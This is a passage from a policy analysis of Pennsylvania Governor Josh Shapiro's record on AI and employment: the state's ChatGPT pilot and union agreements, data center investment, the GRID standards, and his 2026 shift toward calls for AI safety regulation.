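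In March 2025 Shapiro also said the trial had helped cut the time needed to hire a new employee by 30 days, a reduction it can't have achieved alone. The state later attributed most of its faster hiring to procedures it changed in 2023, before the trial began. It had shortened the application period to five days for most jobs outside the civil service and put the administrative steps in a more efficient order. The state also credited AI with a further contribution.

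Chinmayi Sharma, the Fordham law professor who questioned whether reviewers could catch subtle errors, sees a conflict between adopting AI to save time and checking its work thoroughly, which uses up the time saved. The state's answer is to require training and to have people involved in any work generative AI produces. It is also preparing guidance for particular programs, which matters because a general course on responsible AI will not teach a reviewer to spot a wrong income limit in a benefits notice. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in the state's favor that a small trial lets an organization find accuracy problems before every employee has the tool.

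Sharma also worries that a government short of funds might shift spending away from employees. The price of the software makes this more plausible, since a year of ChatGPT for 721 people probably costs less than employing a handful of them. She also doubts that politicians would admit that an AI project had failed and withdraw it. Bry Pardoe, the state's chief information officer, said that the administration was being "thoughtful and deliberate" about where it used AI, but that assurance does not bind anyone writing a budget when money is short.

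Steve Catanese, the president of Local 668, said its members are divided over AI. Most have serious concerns about what it means for their long-term future, while others hope it will lighten their workload. He said some of the benefits are not yet clear because of the limits on data and on current uses. He thinks the union will have to stay vigilant to keep people in the loop as the technology improves. He admits the agreement may not last forever, but defends it on the grounds that almost no other public employees in the country have anything like it.

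### The election and the 2027 contracts

Shapiro easily won a second term on 3 November 2026 (Couloumbis and White, 2026, *Josh Shapiro wins second term as Pennsylvania governor*), defeating Republican Stacy Garrity. Democrats also took control of both chambers of the legislature (Sweitzer, 2026, *Gov. Josh Shapiro lays out priorities with new mandate in Harrisburg*).

The result removes the most immediate threat to the executive order and the March 2025 letter, which was that a new governor could drop them in January. Shapiro will also be easier to hold to account, because he will still be in office as the tools spread and more of the workforce becomes eligible to retire. With his party in control, the legislature could in principle amend Act 195 to require the state to bargain over the effects of AI. No such bill is known in Pennsylvania.

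The contracts with both large unions expire on 30 June 2027, less than six months into the new term, and the unions can raise AI when they negotiate new contracts.

In September 2026, Shapiro called for federal regulation of AI development (Koscinski and Potter, 2026, *Shapiro calls on Trump to regulate artificial intelligence development*), but in these negotiations his own administration is the employer. A ban on layoffs caused by AI would barely constrain the administration if it expects any staff reductions to come through retirements. A rule requiring agencies to refill posts, or to bargain before abolishing a post whose work software has taken over, would constrain it much more. Act 195 would let the state refuse to bargain over some of this as managerial policy. If Shapiro's negotiators accept such a rule anyway, state workers will have a staffing commitment that neither his letter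 nor the known terms of the side letter gave them.

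## Shapiro on AI and jobs outside state government, 2025 to 2026

Neither Shapiro's letter nor the side letter covers Pennsylvanians who work for private employers. In speeches and interviews since March 2025, he has said a lot about the jobs AI investment will bring them and very little about the jobs AI might take away. He has no known proposal specifically for people who lose work to AI.

### Amazon, data centers and the building trades, 2025

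When Shapiro presented the results of the ChatGPT trial in March 2025, he compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Both revolutions eventually made societies richer, but they also wiped out occupations such as handloom weaving, and many weavers never shared in the gains. Shapiro drew a more optimistic lesson from them. He repeated the comparison at the University of Pittsburgh that October, and Government Technology's *Gov. Josh Shapiro Says Pennsylvania Will Lead on AI* quotes him on using the technology to "create jobs, create economic opportunity".

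His main example was Amazon. In June 2025 he announced that the company would spend at least $20 billion on data center campuses in Pennsylvania and create over 1,200 jobs. The next month he appeared with Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican, at a summit on energy and AI at Carnegie Mellon University, where President Trump announced more than $90 billion of investment by 20 companies. Shapiro said his job as governor was "to set the table" for such industries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Shapiro puts politics aside to boost emerging technology jobs*.

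On 11 September, Shapiro called Amazon's investment "a generational change" at AI Horizons, an annual summit in Pittsburgh, as Pittsburgh's Public Source reported. In the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's press release *Governor Shapiro Positions Pennsylvania as a National Leader in Responsible AI*, he said the state was showing the country how to use AI to grow the economy and "empower workers". The release also mentions preparing workers for "the jobs of the future", which implies that jobs will change, but not that anyone will lose one.

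The state also claimed that private investment since Shapiro took office had come to $25.6 billion and created more than 12,400 jobs. Amazon accounted for nearly four-fifths of the money but, if the job total includes its 1,200 jobs, only about a tenth of the jobs. Data centers need expensive computers, buildings and power supplies, but few people to run them. Amazon's plan works out at as much as $17 million per job. In January 2026, the drug company Eli Lilly announced a $3.5 billion factory in the Lehigh Valley with nearly 3,000 jobs, or about $1.2 million per job.

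Data centers appeal to electricians, welders and their unions because construction employs more people, though only until the buildings are finished. At the University of Pittsburgh, Shapiro said the state had trained more than 35,000 people in fields such as welding, electrical engineering and heavy construction, which would strengthen the workforce the AI industry needs. In the same speech, he said, "We cannot afford to fall behind" (Stepler, 2025, *At Pittsburgh summit, Shapiro highlights AI potential for the state*).

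The construction boom has given unions different interests in AI. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, found that the building trades were already benefiting from data centers while other unions concentrated on protecting workers. SEIU Local 668, which has an agreement on AI in state offices, is in the second group. Shapiro has offered construction work to the trades and written commitments to state employees, but neither helps workers such as billing clerks at private hospitals.

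### Local hiring and training in the 2026 budget address

Shapiro discussed AI and the workforce at length on 3 February 2026 in *Governor Shapiro’s 2026-27 Budget Address as Prepared for Delivery*. He still wanted data centers, which he linked to a contest with China for "AI supremacy", but now wanted the state to be selective about them. He announced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards. One requires developers to hire and train local workers and to sign agreements that fund local priorities. The others concern power, water and openness with residents.

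Companies that meet the standards can get faster permits and tax credits. A developer willing to do without that help could ignore the hiring requirement unless the legislature wrote it into law, as Shapiro asked it to. Neither the speech nor the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Unveils 2026–27 Budget Proposal to Keep Doing What’s Working* gives a minimum number of local jobs, a wage, or a length of employment. A developer could plausibly claim to have met the requirement by hiring local electricians for eighteen months and then running the site with a few dozen technicians.

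By then the state was claiming 21,500 new jobs and $39 billion in investment. Its list included the Eli Lilly factory, which the company had announced four days earlier, so the state apparently counts jobs as "created" when employers have promised them but not yet filled them.

In the same address, Shapiro treated Pennsylvania's labor problem as a shortage of workers. He said kindergarten classes were 26% smaller than graduating high school classes, and the state had to make better use of the people it had. About 614,000 adults lacked a high school degree, and nearly 7,500 people were on waiting lists for adult education. He proposed $2.5 million to clear those lists and another $18 million for career and technical education. He also noted that more than 39,000 people had taken part in an apprenticeship during his term.

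Child care, nursing and the skilled trades can fairly be described as short of workers, but the programs Shapiro proposed would poorly suit someone who had lost an office job to software. A 50-year-old insurance claims processor already has a diploma and decades of experience, so an equivalency course wouldn't help. An apprenticeship might eventually lead to a good job, but only after a period on trainee pay. In his passages on AI and job training, Shapiro says nothing about replacing lost wages or retraining people in mid-career because of AI.

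His strongest criticism of AI itself in that speech was about children and about chatbots that pose as doctors. In *AI champion Josh Shapiro leans on tech industry to bear energy costs*, Behr (2026) wrote that Shapiro, until then an "all-in" advocate of data centers, had taken a far harder line on the technology as he began his reelection campaign.

### From "job enhancer" to "real concerns", June to September 2026

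In June 2026 the political scientist Ian Bremmer interviewed Shapiro in Toronto for GZERO World's *Can Pennsylvania’s Governor lead the Dems?* (2026). Bremmer said that Americans were increasingly scared of AI and asked whether the Democrats could be a pro-technology party. Shapiro gave state government as his example of how to use AI. He said that none of the state's workers had been replaced "because we've said this is a job enhancer, not a job replacer".

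He did not say in that answer whether private companies would use AI the same way. He spoke instead about children using chatbots and Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbot had allegedly presented itself as a licensed medical professional. He also wanted a federal body to check AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft before passengers board them. When he listed the GRID conditions for Bremmer, he included power, transparency, water and community benefits but left out local hiring and training.

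On 18 August he signed an executive order limiting data centers. The next morning he told *CBS Mornings* that he did not want developers "running roughshod" over communities, according to CBS News' *Shapiro on placing guardrails on AI data centers in Pennsylvania* (2026). He said conversations with constituents had convinced him that developers were increasingly taking advantage of Pennsylvanians. He described harm to the places where data centers are built. Limiting construction may also mean less work for the building trades, which he seems to have accepted two and a half months before the election.

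His keynote at AI Horizons on 17 September went further. A year earlier he had used the summit to celebrate Amazon and the state's new AI tools. This time he said, "I am not a doomer", and that he did not think it inevitable that AI would take over the world or that someone would use it to kill people. "But I do have real concerns", he said, according to WPXI's *‘I do have real concerns’* (2026). He asked the federal government for strict and enforceable rules, including independent oversight of frontier models (the most advanced AI systems) and more transparency about how companies develop them. He said industry leaders could inform those rules but should not be the only ones to guide them.

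Crow (2026), in *Top AI leaders traded full-blown optimism for apprehension*, reported that Shapiro cited the growing threat of cyberattacks and criticized companies that put "winning the race" ahead of the consequences. Koscinski and Potter add that he wanted the United States to press China for "practical guardrails". In February, however, he had spoken of China mainly as the rival to beat.

Shapiro does not mention workers in any of the lines these journalists quoted. They quoted only part of his keynote, so he may have discussed jobs elsewhere in it, but the demands they reported were all about safety. The economic question did come up at the summit, where Crow found AI leaders who wanted wealth redistributed. The kind of oversight Shapiro requested would do little for someone whose job is at risk. For example, an independent evaluator might establish that a model will not help a criminal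 break into a hospital's computers, but the hospital could still use that model to replace half its billing department.

### Shapiro's forecast and private employers

In March 2025, Shapiro forecast that AI would "never replace" the state's workers. If he thinks AI will always be too limited to do a person's job, the forecast should also hold for workers elsewhere, such as those in a private call center. But it doesn't apply to them if he meant that his administration would choose not to replace people. His explanation to Bremmer, that nobody had been replaced because the state had said the tool was an enhancer, suggests he was describing his administration's choice.

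Call centers would be a good test of the more general forecast, because chatbots can answer many of the questions their employees answer. The companies that run them have not promised to keep people whose work software can do, and they have a financial reason to replace them. That makes "never" a poor forecast for private employers. Some may still keep their agents because customers dislike the chatbot or its mistakes cost more than it saves.

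A fall in call center employment would not prove that AI was replacing people, since companies also cut these jobs when they improve their websites, lose customers or move work to places with lower wages. If an American worker lost a job to a colleague in Manila who uses AI, it would be hard to tell whether the software or the lower wage was responsible.

Shapiro boasted in February that the state's unemployment rate had been below the national rate for 31 months in a row. That comparison cannot show whether AI is eliminating jobs, because Pennsylvania's rate would stay below the national rate if AI raised unemployment by the same amount everywhere. The unemployment rate also doesn't measure lost income, such as that of a former call center worker who now earns less in a shop.

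### What a governor can do about private jobs

As an employer, Shapiro can promise in a contract to keep a caseworker's job even when software could do much of the work. A Pittsburgh bank does not need his agreement to replace its call center with a chatbot. If he told the bank's employees that AI would not replace them, he would be predicting what their managers will do.

Shapiro has some influence over private employers. GRID already attaches a hiring condition to permits and tax credits, and the state could ask companies that receive its aid to report jobs they eliminate because of AI, or to pay for retraining. This would reach only companies that want the aid, and it would be hard to enforce because a company can usually give another reason for a layoff.

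The state can also influence how AI affects jobs through licensing. Its 29 licensing boards issue 170 kinds of license to nurses, pharmacists, barbers and others. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI to protect the public, but the law it sued under also makes it harder for companies to sell software as a substitute for licensed professionals. Workers in unlicensed jobs, such as call center agents and billing clerks, don't have this protection.

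Other politicians have addressed job losses more directly. Two former governors, the Democrat Gina Raimondo of Rhode Island and the Republican Eric Holcomb of Indiana, are working together on the problem (Inskeep, *Two former governors are teaming up to address potential job losses*, 2026). The National Governors Association's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) describes preparing workers for AI as a task for governors of both parties.

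New York Governor Kathy Hochul has a commission working on policies to protect workers across the state as AI changes the labor market. Browne (2026), in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, reported on its meeting with her in early October. The commission was still preparing its recommendations, so it had not yet given New York workers any protection that Pennsylvania workers lack.
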